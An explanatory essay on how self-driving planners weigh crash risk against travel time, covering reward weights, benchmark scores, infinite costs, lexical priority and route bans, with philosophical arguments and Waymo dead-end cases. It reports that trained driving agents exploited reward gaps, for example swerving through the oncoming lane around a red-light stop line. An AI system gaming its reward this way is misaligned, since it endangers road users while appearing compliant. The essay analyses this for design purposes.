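Knox and colleagues propose writing the whole reward in money, so that it needs no separate weights. They would price a death at the value of a statistical life. If a 10 km trip is worth 10 dollars more than staying at home, and the only harm is a death priced at 14 million dollars, then driving and staying at home are equally good at one death per 14 million km. This is only a minimum standard because it compares driving with not driving at all, so a car could meet it and still drive too fast past parked vans.

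Expressing costs in money doesn't remove all the difficulty. If the reward for progress is proportional to distance, a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though most passengers would much prefer the second. Someone still has to decide what half a trip is worth, and that depends on why the passenger is travelling.

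Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found problems with how researchers combine conflicting aims into one number. It also criticised rewards that ignore the driving context and called for a framework for validating reward functions.

### Crash penalties that vary between drivers

In 2025 Cusumano-Towner and colleagues took a different approach to choosing weights, with a simulator called GIGAFLOW. It uses self-play, in which one neural network controls all the cars, cyclists and pedestrians in a simulated town and learns from all their experience. Each road user gets its own randomly drawn reward weights, which the network receives as an input, so some drive cautiously and some will run red lights. After training, an engineer can choose a driving style by changing the weights, including the crash penalty, without retraining the network.

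Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then gave every car weights that put safety first. The cars averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, compared with 829,000 km per reported crash for American drivers. But the same network drove all the traffic in that test, with the same priority on safety, and the simulator supplied the positions of nearby road users without cameras or radar. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested self-play planners trained without randomised weights, first among copies of themselves and then among cars that follow a simple rule-based model. Their at-fault collision rate was higher among the rule-based cars, and the gap widened when the reward included extra terms for comfort and lane-keeping. The paper credits GIGAFLOW's random weights with closing much of this kind of gap, but notes that engineers must then search for a good range of weights instead of a good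 set.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) give figures for a similar system, which they hope to use on real roads in Tartu, Estonia. A car earns 0.25 points for each waypoint it reaches, with up to eight waypoints about five seconds apart. The crash penalty is a weight between 0 and 1, multiplied by 1 plus a tenth of the speed in metres per second. At 36 km/h and the highest weight, the penalty is 2 points, the same as the car earns for reaching eight waypoints.

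Knox and colleagues' test gives a rough idea of how many crashes this setting accepts. Counting only waypoints and the crash penalty, a full trip scores 2, a crash halfway scores −1 and staying parked scores 0. Driving and staying parked therefore score the same on average when the car crashes about once every 400 metres, which is more lenient than LeTS-Drive. The real distance is somewhat longer, because at this weight a crash also ends the drive and forfeits any later rewards.

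The trained cars crashed far less often than that, since a car usually gives up very little by avoiding a crash. A crash penalty matters most when the car can gain something by risking a crash. Sisask and colleagues found that raising the penalty for hitting the edge of the road made no difference once its weight passed 0.25, probably because the cars had little to gain by hitting it. Very low weights did matter for collisions between vehicles. In 49% of these, at least one car had a weight below 0.1, although only 19% of randomly chosen pairs would include such a car. Sisask and colleagues still consider their planners' collision rate too high for real roads.

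The penalties also missed some traffic violations. The cars lost points for crossing the stop line at a red light, so some drove around the line through the oncoming lane. They did this in about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected. The researchers had set no penalty for failing to yield to pedestrians, and the car stopped in only 39% of 64 scenes with someone waiting at a crosswalk.

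GIGAFLOW has a related problem with red lights. Its training gives later rewards less weight, so a car can lose more reward by waiting long enough at a red light than by running it. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues dealt with this by keeping every red light in training to ten seconds or less. They also reduced the penalty for waiting by switching off a small time penalty while the car was stationary. Their collision penalty rises with speed and uses the same weight for vehicles and pedestrians, so hitting a person is penalised no more than hitting a lorry at the same speed unless an engineer adds a separate term. *SHRED* (2026) does use separate rewards for cars, cyclists and pedestrians, though these depend on which kind of road user is learning.

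### Learning the price from human drivers

Designers can also infer the weights from recorded human driving, assuming that people already make reasonable trades between safety and time. Motional's planner, which uses a learned scoring model, works roughly this way. But we can learn little from ordinary driving about how much weight to give a crash. On the street with parked cars, for example, a driver's choice of 30 km/h would fit a very wide range of weights for a death. Knox and colleagues add that nobody can fully check a learned reward function without already knowing the right one. They suggest running their crash tests on learned rewards too.

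Human recordings can also supplement an engineer's reward. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that planners trained only to maximise reward may drive unpredictably around people, and adds a reward for behaving as a model of human driving would. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) tested how much recorded driving this kind of training needs. With 100 training maps and no human data, the planner caused a collision in 28.9% of tests among rule-based traffic. Adding thirty minutes of human driving cut this to 16.8%, while adding three hours cut it only to 21.8%. With 50,000 maps and no human data, the rate was 3.8%, so in these tests adding maps helped much more than adding human driving.

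A reward for driving like a human raises the cost of crashing if the recorded drivers rarely crash, but the extra cost isn't stated as a number. To find the total cost of a crash, an engineer would have to calculate it from the scores of whole trips, as in Knox and colleagues' test.

### Scores that fall to zero

Benchmark scores often seem much stricter about collisions. NAVSIM, a benchmark that tests planned trajectories in recorded traffic scenes, uses the PDMS, which *PlanWAM* (2026) gives as

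$$\text{PDMS} = NC \cdot DAC \cdot \frac{5\,TTC + 5\,EP + 2\,C}{12}$$

NC is the gate for collisions that the car causes, and DAC is the gate for leaving the drivable area. *Driving on Registers* (2026) explains that the planner can trade TTC (keeping clear of imminent collisions), EP (progress) and C (comfort) against each other.

NAVSIM averages the score over many scenes, so a crash loses at most one scene's marks, even though the collision gate looks like a ban. A car that stands still safely and comfortably scores 7/12, because it loses only the points for progress. A planner that drove perfectly in seven scenes out of twelve and crashed in the other five would therefore tie with one that never moved. Each scene covers a four-second plan, according to *FPD-Drive* (2026). At 36 km/h, and with each crash halfway through its scene, the planner that crashed would average one collision about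 every 76 metres.

The same arithmetic also affects comparisons between planners that rarely crash. Suppose one planner drives perfectly in 99 scenes and hits someone in the hundredth, for an average of 99%. Another never crashes but scores 0.97 for progress in every scene, so its average is 98.75% and it ranks below the planner that hit someone. Any planner trained with the PDMS as its reward learns from the same trade-off between crashes and progress.

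*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) lists the weights for the second version of NAVSIM, under which a stationary car could score 11/16, slightly more than in the first version. The second version also adds factors for running a red light and driving the wrong way, so running a red light lowers the score as much as hitting a pedestrian. If the recorded human driver failed a measure in a scene, the planner gets full marks for that measure whatever it does.

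Some collisions reduce the score to zero, but *FlowR2A* (2026) explains that hitting a static object only halves it. The car is at fault if it hits something with its front, hits something stationary, or has a side collision while straddling lanes or outside the drivable area. Other collisions do not lower this score.

Other benchmarks set different penalties. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that CARLA penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting a vehicle. nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded driving, has no penalty for running a red light. Doing so can even raise the score, because nuPlan rewards progress and penalises hard braking.

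A benchmark could make the penalty much harsher by giving a planner zero overall for a single at-fault crash in any scene. Good driving in other scenes could not then make up for the crash, and a planner that never moved would outscore every planner that had caused one.

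## What an infinite cost does to the calculation

Someone who finds the published crash penalties too low might say that no saving of time can justify a death, which gives a death an infinite cost. A planner could apply that cost in four different ways. It could put a real infinity into the expected-cost formula. It could compare the chance of a death first and consider delay only to break ties, a rule philosophers call lexical priority. It could reject every option that carries any chance of a death. Or it could use an ordinary number so large that it is meant to outweigh everything else.

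We can see how these differ by adding two options, driving at 5 km/h and staying parked, to the earlier example of the street with 200 metres of parked cars. The risks are still invented. Staying parked carries a tiny risk because the car's brake might fail and let it roll into someone.

| Option | Time | Chance of killing a pedestrian | Total cost at 14 million dollars a death |
|---|---|---|---|
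| 50 km/h | 14.4 s | 1 in 10 million | 1.72 dollars |
| 30 km/h | 24 s | 1 in 100 million | 0.67 dollars |
| 15 km/h | 48 s | 1 in 200 million | 1.14 dollars |
| 5 km/h | 144 s | 1 in a billion | 3.21 dollars |
| Staying parked | no trip | 1 in a trillion | the value of the lost trip |

At that price, 30 km/h is still the cheapest speed. The car would choose 5 km/h over 15 km/h only if a death cost more than about 533 million dollars.

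### A true infinity

Infinity times 1 in 10 million is infinity, and so is infinity times 1 in a trillion. Adding a few cents for delay leaves both infinite. All five options therefore cost the same, and the planner cannot rank them. If the program keeps the first option it examines and switches only when it finds a cheaper one, the car drives at whichever speed comes first in the list, which could be 50 km/h.

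An engineer can write a program that assigns an infinite cost to an outcome, because standard computer arithmetic includes a value for infinity. In that arithmetic, zero times infinity gives an error value called "not a number". If only one option had exactly zero probability of leading to that outcome, it would be the only option that should have a finite cost, but the software would fail to calculate a usable cost for it.

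*Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018) discusses a similar case, in which an official has to decide whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars. Passengers would enjoy the faster rides, but some people crossing the road might misjudge the cars' speed and die. The official believes that no amount of passenger satisfaction could justify a death, so she gives deaths an infinite negative value. Both the higher limit and the current one carry some chance of extra deaths, so both have an expected value of minus infinity. Lee-Stronach points out that such a view would permit everything, rather than forbid everything as some critics think. Under expected-value theory, any option tied for best is permissible, however bad it is, and here all the options tie.

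The best-known argument that uses an infinite value has the same flaw. Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century French mathematician, argued that people should believe in God even if they think God's existence is unlikely. He reasoned that a believer gains an infinite reward if God exists, and that even a small chance of that reward is worth more than any finite pleasure the believer gives up.

The philosopher Alan Hájek objected in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (2003) that Pascal's argument doesn't favour believing in God over almost anything else a person might do. Suppose someone tosses a coin and resolves to believe only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so tossing the coin has the same expected value as believing. So does buying a lottery ticket and resolving to believe only if it wins. Almost any action leaves some chance of ending up a believer, so almost every action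 has the same infinite expected value. Similarly, if a collision has infinite cost, careful and reckless driving have the same infinite expected cost as long as each carries some chance of a collision, even though careful driving makes one less likely.

### Lexical priority

The planner can avoid the tie by leaving out infinity and comparing options in two steps. It picks the option with the lowest chance of a death, and considers delay only if two options have exactly the same chance. Lee-Stronach proposes this method for the official. Each outcome gets one finite value for public safety and another for passenger satisfaction, and the official compares expected safety first. In his example, there is a 5% chance that pedestrians will be careless, which would reduce safety by 1,000 units under the higher limit and by 2 under the current one. The expected losses are 50 and 0.1, so the official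 keeps the current limit.

Under this rule, the car ranks 30 km/h above 50, 15 above 30, 5 above 15, and staying parked above driving at any speed. The same happens on every other street, so the car never leaves home. It would drive only if the risk of driving fell below the tiny risk of staying parked.

This result depends partly on counting only the deaths that the car causes. If the passenger drives an older car instead, that trip may be more dangerous, but the planner doesn't count that risk. A planner that predicted what people do when the car stays parked might sometimes set off.

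Even when staying parked isn't an option, lexical priority lets a tiny difference in the risk of death outweigh any other cost. Suppose the planner estimates the chance of a death at 10 in a billion on one route and 9 in a billion on a second route that takes an hour longer. The car takes the second route. At 14 million dollars a death, the difference in risk is worth 1.4 cents, while an hour of one passenger's time is worth about 20 dollars. At those prices, the detour would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of a death by about 1,400 in a billion.

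No planner can estimate such risks to within one in a billion. If the two routes are equally dangerous, and the errors are as likely to favour one as the other, the car takes the hour-long detour half the time for no reason. Adding more routes makes this worse, because the route with the lowest estimate tends to be one whose risk the planner has badly underestimated. Delay and comfort hardly ever affect the choice, since two estimates with sixteen digits almost never tie.

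An engineer might treat risks within 10% of each other as tied, but then the planner's preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three routes have risks of 10, 10.9 and 11.8 in a billion, and the riskier ones are quicker. The planner prefers the middle route to the safest, and the riskiest to the middle one, because each pair ties on risk and the second route is always quicker. But it also prefers the safest to the riskiest, because their risks differ by 18%. Sorting risks into fixed bands avoids the cycle, though a tiny error can still move a route from one band to the next.

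### A ban on any chance of a death

If the planner rejects every option with a nonzero chance of killing someone, it rejects all five, including staying parked. The problem has no feasible solution on this street or any other real street. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) shows that moral rules can fail in the same way. Someone who believes in never breaking a promise can't be sure that a given act doesn't break one they made long ago and forgot. If any chance of breaking a promise makes an act wrong, everything they could do is wrong.

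In software the ban may look milder, because the planner rejects an option only if its model detects a risk of death. The better the planner predicts such risks, the stricter the ban becomes. Suppose it simulates 1,000 possible futures for each speed and rejects the speed if anyone dies in any of them. A risk of 1 in 100 million would turn up in about one check in 100,000, so the car could almost always drive at 30 km/h. If the engineer simulated more futures, the planner would reject more options, until none remained. If the model left out people behind parked vans, the car could drive at 50 km/h.

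The software still has to do something when it has rejected every option. Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* gives formal proofs of which kinds of rule-based theory can cope with risk. Lee-Stronach distinguishes absolute rules that judge an option by itself from those that compare it with the alternatives. His example is someone forced to play Russian roulette on a victim with either five or six bullets in the gun. Both are wrong, but five is less wrong because the victim has some chance of surviving. A planner that followed the comparative rule could always choose the option with the lowest chance of a death. But this again gives lexical priority to avoiding deaths, so the car stays parked.

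### A very large number

A large finite cost does produce a ranking, because the probabilities still affect the result. Suppose a death costs a quadrillion dollars. The expected cost of deaths is then 10 million dollars at 30 km/h, 5 million at 15 km/h and 1 million at 5 km/h. Unless the trip is worth about a million dollars, the car stays parked, just as it does under lexical priority.

The large number also causes numerical difficulties. Gerdes and Thornton call a problem with such uneven costs "poorly conditioned" and warn that the planner may produce rapidly changing commands or extreme actions. They see a similar difficulty in Pascal's wager.

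An optimiser may start from a rough trajectory and improve it in small steps, like someone walking downhill in fog. If the collision term has a million times the weight of the comfort term, the ground is about a million times steeper in one direction than in another, a problem engineers call ill-conditioning. Steps short enough for the steep slope make little progress along the gentle one, so reaching the bottom may take something like a million steps. The planner has only a fraction of a second, so it may have to use an unfinished answer.

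Faster methods account for the difference in steepness, but they have to solve a set of equations in which rounding errors can grow. As a common rule of thumb, the answer can lose one digit of accuracy for each factor of ten between the steepest and gentlest directions, so it can lose six digits when the factor is a million. Single precision, a number format that many chips use for speed, keeps about seven digits, which would leave one reliable digit for the steering angle. Rescaling the problem sometimes helps.

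Rounding can also make small costs disappear. In single precision, numbers near 10 million are stored as whole numbers. If two paths each have $10 million in expected costs from deaths, plus delays worth 20 and 40 cents, the computer stores both totals as exactly 10,000,000. The planner then ranks the paths equally, even though one is quicker. Lexical priority would at least have used the delay to break the tie.

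A very large cost can make a car drive abruptly even if the arithmetic is perfect. Suppose a noisy sensor reading raises the estimated chance of a death by one in a billion. If a death is assigned a cost of 14 million dollars, this adds 1.4 cents and the car hardly reacts. If the cost is a quadrillion dollars, the same reading adds a million dollars, so the car will brake hard or swerve to remove the extra risk. The next reading may lower the estimate again, and the car would then reverse the manoeuvre.

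A hard constraint against collisions avoids the need for a huge weight, but it requires a cut-off below which the car ignores small probabilities of a collision. Philosophers have faced much the same problem.

### Two streets and a threshold

In ethics, absolutism is the view that some kinds of act are wrong whatever good they would do. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, challenged it with a case about a skier who is endangering several people's lives. Someone could save them by killing the skier, but doesn't know whether he is endangering them on purpose. As Huemer reports the case, Smith and Jackson assume that an absolutist would forbid the killing if the danger is unintentional. The absolutist then has to say how sure the rescuer must be that it is intentional. Many absolutists would reject this assumption about what they forbid, so Huemer prefers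 an example about criminal trials.

Absolutism, like any theory that uses lexical priority, needs to specify how high the chance of doing something forbidden must be to rule out an act. Huemer considers three answers. If any chance is enough, the theory forbids nearly everything. If only certainty is enough, the rule almost never applies, because almost nothing is certain. The third answer is to set a threshold, so that benefits can justify a risk below it but never one above it.

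Suppose the threshold is a 1.5 in 100 million chance of killing someone. A car comes to two streets like the one in the table, each with a risk of 1 in 100 million at 30 km/h. The rule lets the car drive down either street alone. But a trip down both carries a risk of almost exactly 2 in 100 million, so the rule forbids it.

This is strange because driving down the first street doesn't make the second more dangerous. Two acts that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. In Huemer's example, a bomb disposal expert can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but the bomb explodes if she cuts both. The two streets don't interact like this. With a finite cost, the calculation is consistent because the expected cost of the trip is the sum of the expected costs of the streets.

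Huemer argues against applying the threshold to the combined risk of everything an agent does. He imagines a court system that convicts people only when the chance of their innocence is a thousandth of the threshold. Over millions of trials it will almost certainly convict someone innocent, so the rule forbids the whole system. If a fleet of driverless taxis had a limit on its total risk, each mile would use up part of it, and a taxi might have to slow down because other taxis had been driving in another city. If each taxi had its own limit, two identical taxis might have to take the same street at different speeds because one had driven more that day. Similarly, Huemer notes that one jury might be allowed to convict at 95% certainty while another needs 99% because it has already convicted someone who had a 4% chance of being innocent.

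Another reply puts the limit on the risk to each person. Driving down both streets would then be allowed, because different people are at risk on each. In Huemer's counterexample, a soldier can end a war in more than one way, and the limit is a 10% risk per innocent person. He may not shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, but he may destroy one of ten cities at random, killing a million innocent people, because each resident faces a risk of only 10%. On the road, a limit of 1 in a million per person would stop a car from exposing one cyclist to a risk of 1.1 in a million, but would let it expose each of 1,000 people in a crowd to a risk of 0.9 in a million, although the expected number of deaths is about 800 times higher.

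Lee-Stronach thinks the contradiction arises because nobody has said exactly what the threshold applies to. His official could ask separately whether pedestrians are careless on weekdays and at weekends, or she could ask whether they are ever careless. Once she settles on one question, her answers no longer conflict. An engineer could likewise apply the limit only to whole trips, and engineers who use risk limits already have to fix a period or a stretch of road. But in the example, whether the car may drive at all depends on this choice, and the threshold gives no basis for choosing between streets and trips. Lee-Stronach accepts that a fuller moral theory has to settle such questions, for instance by considering whether some group bears an unfair share of the risk.

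Huemer himself would replace the infinite weight with a finite one. If a weight of W counts against an act that is certain to do the forbidden thing, then p × W counts against an act with a chance p of doing it, as in the expected-cost formula. W can be large enough that only extreme circumstances outweigh it.

### What absolutists can say in reply

Absolutists can accept this kind of arithmetic. Lazar's *Duty and Doubt* argues that deontologists have little to fear from simple decision theory, although it looks much like consequentialism. Many defenders of absolute rules say instead that people should ignore small enough chances. Barrington's *Deontological decision theory* (2022) calls this "discounting" and cites several philosophers who have used it in this debate.

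Lee-Stronach includes a version of it in his defence of lexical priority. Suppose the higher speed limit would make pedestrians more alert, leaving only a 0.1% chance that they are careless and 1,000 units of safety are lost. Under the current limit, there is a 45% chance of losing 2 units. The expected loss is 1 unit under the higher limit and 0.9 under the current one, so lexical priority requires the official to keep the current limit, however much passengers would gain from raising it. Lee-Stronach lets her ignore any possibility that is much less likely than the alternative, for example one with odds below 1 to 99. She then ignores the 0.1% chance and raises the limit.

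Discounting risks below a cut-off lets a car with lexical priority leave home and gives a car with a ban some options to choose from. It also helps with a true infinity, although options with risks above the cut-off still tie. But the planner then ignores every risk below the cut-off. With the cut-off at odds of 1 to 99, it would ignore every possible death in the street table and drive at 50 km/h to save time. If it assigned each death a cost of 14 million dollars instead, it would drive at 30 km/h.

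Lee-Stronach recommends the probability cut-off that gives the best results as a general rule, given the stakes, the quality of the information and the time available. The cut-off should therefore be much lower for a car. He concedes that this defence rests on human limitations, and that the problem could return for an agent able to handle extremely small probabilities. A planner multiplies tiny numbers as easily as large ones. The better reason for it to ignore tiny probabilities is that its estimates of them are unreliable, but uncertainty about a risk can be a reason to slow down.

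Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) argue in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* that orthodox expected utility theory can accommodate, under risk, beliefs such as that saving one life is better than preventing any number of mild headaches. Lee-Stronach's thesis shows how this can work with finite values. Saving a life is worth 10 units. Each further headache cured adds less than the one before, so the total approaches 10 but never reaches it. A life therefore outweighs any number of headaches, but curing ten thousand headaches for certain is worth about 5 units, more than the 0.1 units for a 1% chance of saving a life.

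A planner could put a similar ceiling on the cost of delay. If the ceiling is 14 million dollars, the same as the price of a death, no traffic jam could justify a certain death. The delays on the street cost only cents, far below the ceiling, so the car still drives at 30 km/h. With a lower ceiling of 1.4 million dollars, no delay could justify a chance of 10% or more of killing someone. A ceiling preserves the conviction that no amount of saved time is worth a life, without any of the four kinds of infinite cost.

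The ceiling on the value of time saved brings back the problem that two acts can each be acceptable alone but unacceptable together. Suppose two manoeuvres each carry a 9% chance of killing someone, at an expected cost of 1.26 million dollars, and each would clear a jam so vast that the time saved is worth almost 1.4 million. Together they carry a 17% chance of killing someone, at an expected cost of 2.4 million dollars, but the time saved is still worth less than 1.4 million if the planner counts both jams together. Lee-Stronach finds the same problem with charity. A donor who pays in instalments and values each one separately will put a higher total value on curing the same headaches. This hardly matters for ordinary driving, because the risks and delays are much smaller.

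Other absolutists could say that their rule forbids only knowingly killing someone. A person who drives at 30 km/h past parked cars doesn't knowingly kill anyone, even if one such drive in 100 million ends in a death. Lee-Stronach mentions a proposal of this kind by Yoaav Isaacs, who did not finally endorse it. Under this narrower ban, the planner would discard any path that runs through a person it has clearly detected, and handle less certain dangers with finite costs. This argument doesn't defend lexical priority or a truly infinite cost, because both apply to any chance of a death, however small.

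The rule must still specify how probable an outcome has to be to count as known. If it requires certainty, the ban never applies, because sensors can always be wrong. If 99% is enough, the ban has a threshold again. Basing the rule on intention has the same problem. Huemer considers the doctrine of double effect, which forbids intentional harm to innocent people but can allow harm that is only a foreseen side effect. The doctrine must still specify how small the chance of innocence has to be before someone may intentionally harm a person who is probably guilty.

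If a taxi company's fleet makes a billion passes, each with a 1 in 100 million chance of a death, the company should expect about ten deaths, even though any single pass is very unlikely to cause one. Huemer raises this problem for the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that knowingly punishing an innocent person is always wrong. Anyone who sets up a working court system knows that it will punish some innocent people.

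A defender of the ban can reply that knowing someone will die somewhere is different from knowing that a particular act will kill a particular person. Lee-Stronach's distinction between risks to identified people and risks to people in general partly supports this reply. The ban would then protect a pedestrian the car can see, but it would not settle whether the company's cars should pass people they can't see at 30 km/h or 15 km/h. Over a billion passes, the expected deaths would be ten at the higher speed and five at the lower.

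## How absolute prohibitions distort routes

On a single street, the planner can only choose how fast to drive. When it chooses a route, it can also avoid that street, so a strict rule against one kind of harm may send the car on a long detour over roads where other people face other dangers.

### Pricing a street and deleting it

Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the cheapest chain of road segments, works outwards from the start, always continuing from the junction it can reach most cheaply. To make it consider risk as well as time, an engineer can give each segment this cost for a car with one passenger:

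$$\text{cost of a segment} = w\,t + V\,r$$

As before, w is the price of an hour and V is the price of a death. The segment takes t hours, and r is the chance that driving it kills someone.

Suppose the engineer adds a charge of 3 dollars to the street outside a school at closing time. If one passenger's time is valued at 20 dollars an hour, the charge is equivalent to nine minutes. The car goes round the school if the detour takes less than nine minutes, and otherwise drives past it. If the engineer instead deletes the street from the map, which has the same effect as giving it an infinite cost, the car will take a detour of any length. If there is no other way through, the algorithm finds no route and the car can't make the trip. Someone who lives on the street can't take a taxi home at that hour, unless the deletion applies only to through traffic.

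How much travel time deleting a street adds depends on the roads around it. Deleting one of two parallel streets that cross a railway might add a minute to a trip, while deleting both might add half an hour because the next crossing is several kilometres away. An engineer who reviews dangerous streets one at a time can therefore approve a set of bans that nearly cuts off a neighbourhood, even though each ban seemed to add little time.

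### Three routes across a town

In this invented example, a car with one passenger can take three routes across a town. The passenger's time is worth 20 dollars an hour and a death costs 14 million dollars. "Other deaths" are those of the passenger and people in other vehicles.

| Route | Time | Pedestrian deaths per 100 million trips | Other deaths per 100 million trips | Cost of time (dollars) | Expected cost of deaths (dollars) | Total (dollars) |
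|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 min | 2 | 1 | 3.33 | 0.42 | 3.75 |
| Main road | 12 min | 1 | 1.2 | 4.00 | 0.31 | 4.31 |
| Ring road | 40 min | 0.9 | 15 | 13.33 | 2.23 | 15.56 |

The car takes the direct route. The main road costs 67 cents more in time but prevents 0.8 deaths per 100 million trips, so it becomes the cheapest route once a life is priced above about 83 million dollars. The ring road is the slowest route and the most dangerous overall, so it is never the cheapest at any finite price that applies to all deaths equally.

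Suppose the engineer gives only pedestrian deaths an infinite cost, and the planner applies it as lexical priority, comparing pedestrian risk before anything else. The ring road has a slightly lower pedestrian risk than any other route, so the car takes it. The trip takes 28 minutes longer than on the main road, and its total chance of a death is about seven times as high. Over a billion trips, 10 pedestrians and 12 other people would die on the main road, compared with 9 pedestrians and 150 other people on the ring road. Taking the ring road would therefore save one pedestrian but lead to 138 more deaths among drivers and passengers.

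There are decent reasons to give pedestrians extra weight, since they gain nothing from the trip. A finite weight can do this and still keep the car on the main road, for example if a pedestrian's death counts ten times as much as any other. The ring road would have the lowest cost only if the engineer valued a pedestrian's life at more than 11 billion dollars and everyone else's at 14 million.

If every death has infinite cost, the planner also chooses the main road, because that route has the lowest total risk. Many people would prefer this to the direct route, which kills eight more people per billion trips to save each passenger two minutes. But the planner would also choose a three-hour route if it were slightly safer, and may refuse the trip altogether if it has that option.

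### Forbidden states in a simulated city

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, tested absolute rules in a simulated city where a car drives between places such as Home, School and Office. They object to mixing ethics into the cost function, partly because a small change in the weights can change the driving a great deal. Their planner looks for the quickest policy that satisfies a separate moral rule. (A policy is a complete plan, with an action for every situation the car might meet.)

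The city has streets, county roads and highways, with speed limits of 25, 45 and 75 mph. After turning onto a road, the car observes whether pedestrian traffic is light (80% probability) or heavy. It then chooses to drive 10 mph under the limit, at the limit or 10 mph over it.

Svegliato and colleagues tried three kinds of rule. The first forbids certain states, and a policy complies only if its chance of entering them is exactly zero. In the milder version, the car may never exceed the speed limit. In the stricter version, it must also stay below the limit when pedestrian traffic is heavy. The second kind gives the car duties, with a penalty for neglecting each one, and the expected total penalty must stay within a set tolerance. The car should drive carefully and, less importantly, avoid dawdling when few people are about. The third kind allows the car to do only what a model driver would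 do. In one version, the model driver avoids highways and crowded places such as School and College.

To measure what a rule costs, they define the "price of morality":

$$\psi = \max_s \left| V^{\pi^*_\rho}(s) - V^{\pi^*}(s) \right|$$

V(s) is the value of following a policy from situation s, and in this city it reflects driving time. π\* is the best policy without the rule, and π\*ᵨ is the best policy that obeys it. The formula takes the largest loss over all situations. On three navigation tasks, the losses came to these percentages of the unrestricted policy's value:

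| Rule | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden: speeding | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Forbidden: speeding, or driving at the limit among many pedestrians | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties, tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Model driver with cautious speeds | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
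| Model driver who also avoids highways and crowded places | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

The forbidden states distorted the car's driving only slightly. In the trip that Svegliato and colleagues illustrate, the car still took the shortest route but drove more slowly. The car could obey the ban because the ban applied to its own speed. It sees how many pedestrians are nearby before it picks a speed, so it can reduce the chance of entering a forbidden state to exactly zero. A real car could not reduce its chance of killing a pedestrian to zero.

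Only the rule against highways and crowded places changed the route, and the penalty varied widely from trip to trip. Compared with the same model driver without that rule, it added about 20 percentage points on the first task, 72 on the second and 2 on the third. In the illustrated trip, the unrestricted car takes three roads, the last of them a highway, while the car that avoids highways takes five, by way of a pizza place, a grocery store and the town hall.

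This simulation makes it hard to judge whether the longer route is safer for pedestrians, because heavy pedestrian traffic is equally likely on every road, including highways. With a 20% chance on each road, the car has a 49% chance of meeting heavy pedestrian traffic at least once on three roads and a 67% chance on five. In a real town the difference would probably be larger, since few people walk on a highway.

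The tolerance capped the total penalty for the drive but let the planner incur it on any road. With a tolerance of 9, the car drove cautiously for most of the illustrated trip but used its allowance on the first road. There it sometimes exceeded the speed limit when pedestrian traffic was light, and it drove at the limit when pedestrian traffic was heavy.

Svegliato and colleagues call a system "unrealizable" if no policy satisfies its moral rule. For example, a car that must avoid School would presumably have no compliant plan for a passenger who wants to go there. They say the developer should then reconsider the rule, and could change the task model or relax the rule if that seems safe. A developer can do this before a trip, but a car whose last permitted road closes halfway through one needs a new plan before the developer can revise the rule.

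Seven experts in planning and robotics took part in a small user study. They had to keep the car from breaking a speed rule more than once per trip on average, and from ever speeding among heavy pedestrian traffic. Each expert did this twice, once by editing the reward function and once by setting duties and a tolerance. With duties, every resulting policy met the requirements and was as fast as those requirements allowed. With rewards, most policies were either too aggressive or slower than necessary. The work took 24 minutes on average with duties and 45 with rewards.

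The study included only seven people, and its task suited the duties. "At most once on average" is already a limit on an expected total, so the expert could enter it almost as stated, whereas someone editing rewards had to find the right weight by trial and error. The reward function would have been easier to use if the requirement had been to slow down wherever the reduction in risk was worth more than the time lost. The study gives engineers a reason to write a limit as a limit, but no reason to prefer a ban, because the winning method allowed an average of up to one violation per trip.

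### Cars in dead ends

A strange route doesn't prove that a driverless car is following a hidden ban. Waymo tells riders on a help page that its cars may take a different route from a human driver, for instance to avoid a busy intersection. It doesn't say whether its planner assigns the intersection a finite cost or excludes it entirely. Two well-known cases are also less clear than they first seem.

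In 2021, neighbours on 15th Avenue in San Francisco complained that Waymo test cars, with human drivers on board, kept entering their dead-end block, turning round and leaving. One resident counted up to 50 on some days, according to CBS News' *Self-driving cars keep turning down a dead-end San Francisco street*. According to Silicon UK, Lake Street crosses 15th Avenue just before the dead end. The city had made Lake Street a Slow Street, closed to through traffic so that people could walk and cycle there.

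Waymo blamed this restriction in a statement to Crowe (2021), published in *Why Waymo’s cars keep hitting same SF dead-end street*. Cars heading north on that block had to make a U-turn because of the signs on Lake Street. Waymo denied that its technology was confused or that its map was wrong.

Waymo confirmed that the cars turned around because of a ban on one street, but the ban doesn't explain why so many of them entered the block. A planner that had deleted Lake Street would treat the block as a dead end, and the lowest-cost route enters a dead end only if the car has a reason to go there. Crowe asked Waymo what the cars were doing in the area and had received no answer when he published.

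Broke-Ass Stuart's *Self-Driving Cars Getting Stuck In The Richmond* suggested that a map might be at fault, since Google Maps appeared to show 15th Avenue as a way through to the park. That would contradict Waymo's denial. The post also included a resident's complaint that Waymo was sending more than 30 cars a day along a test route across Lake Street. If the cars were following a fixed test route, the planner may not have been computing the lowest-cost path at all. The planner's map may also have shown Lake Street as an open road, with the cars reacting to the signs only when they got there.

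The Atlanta case is even weaker evidence of a hidden ban. In the spring of 2026, empty Waymo taxis began driving into Battleview Drive, a cul-de-sac, and turning round at the end. A resident told WSB-TV that 50 had come through between six and seven one morning. Good Morning America's *Empty Waymo vehicles swarm Atlanta cul-de-sac* (2026) reported that the first cars appeared about two months before the story reached national television, and that groups of them came only in the last few weeks before that.

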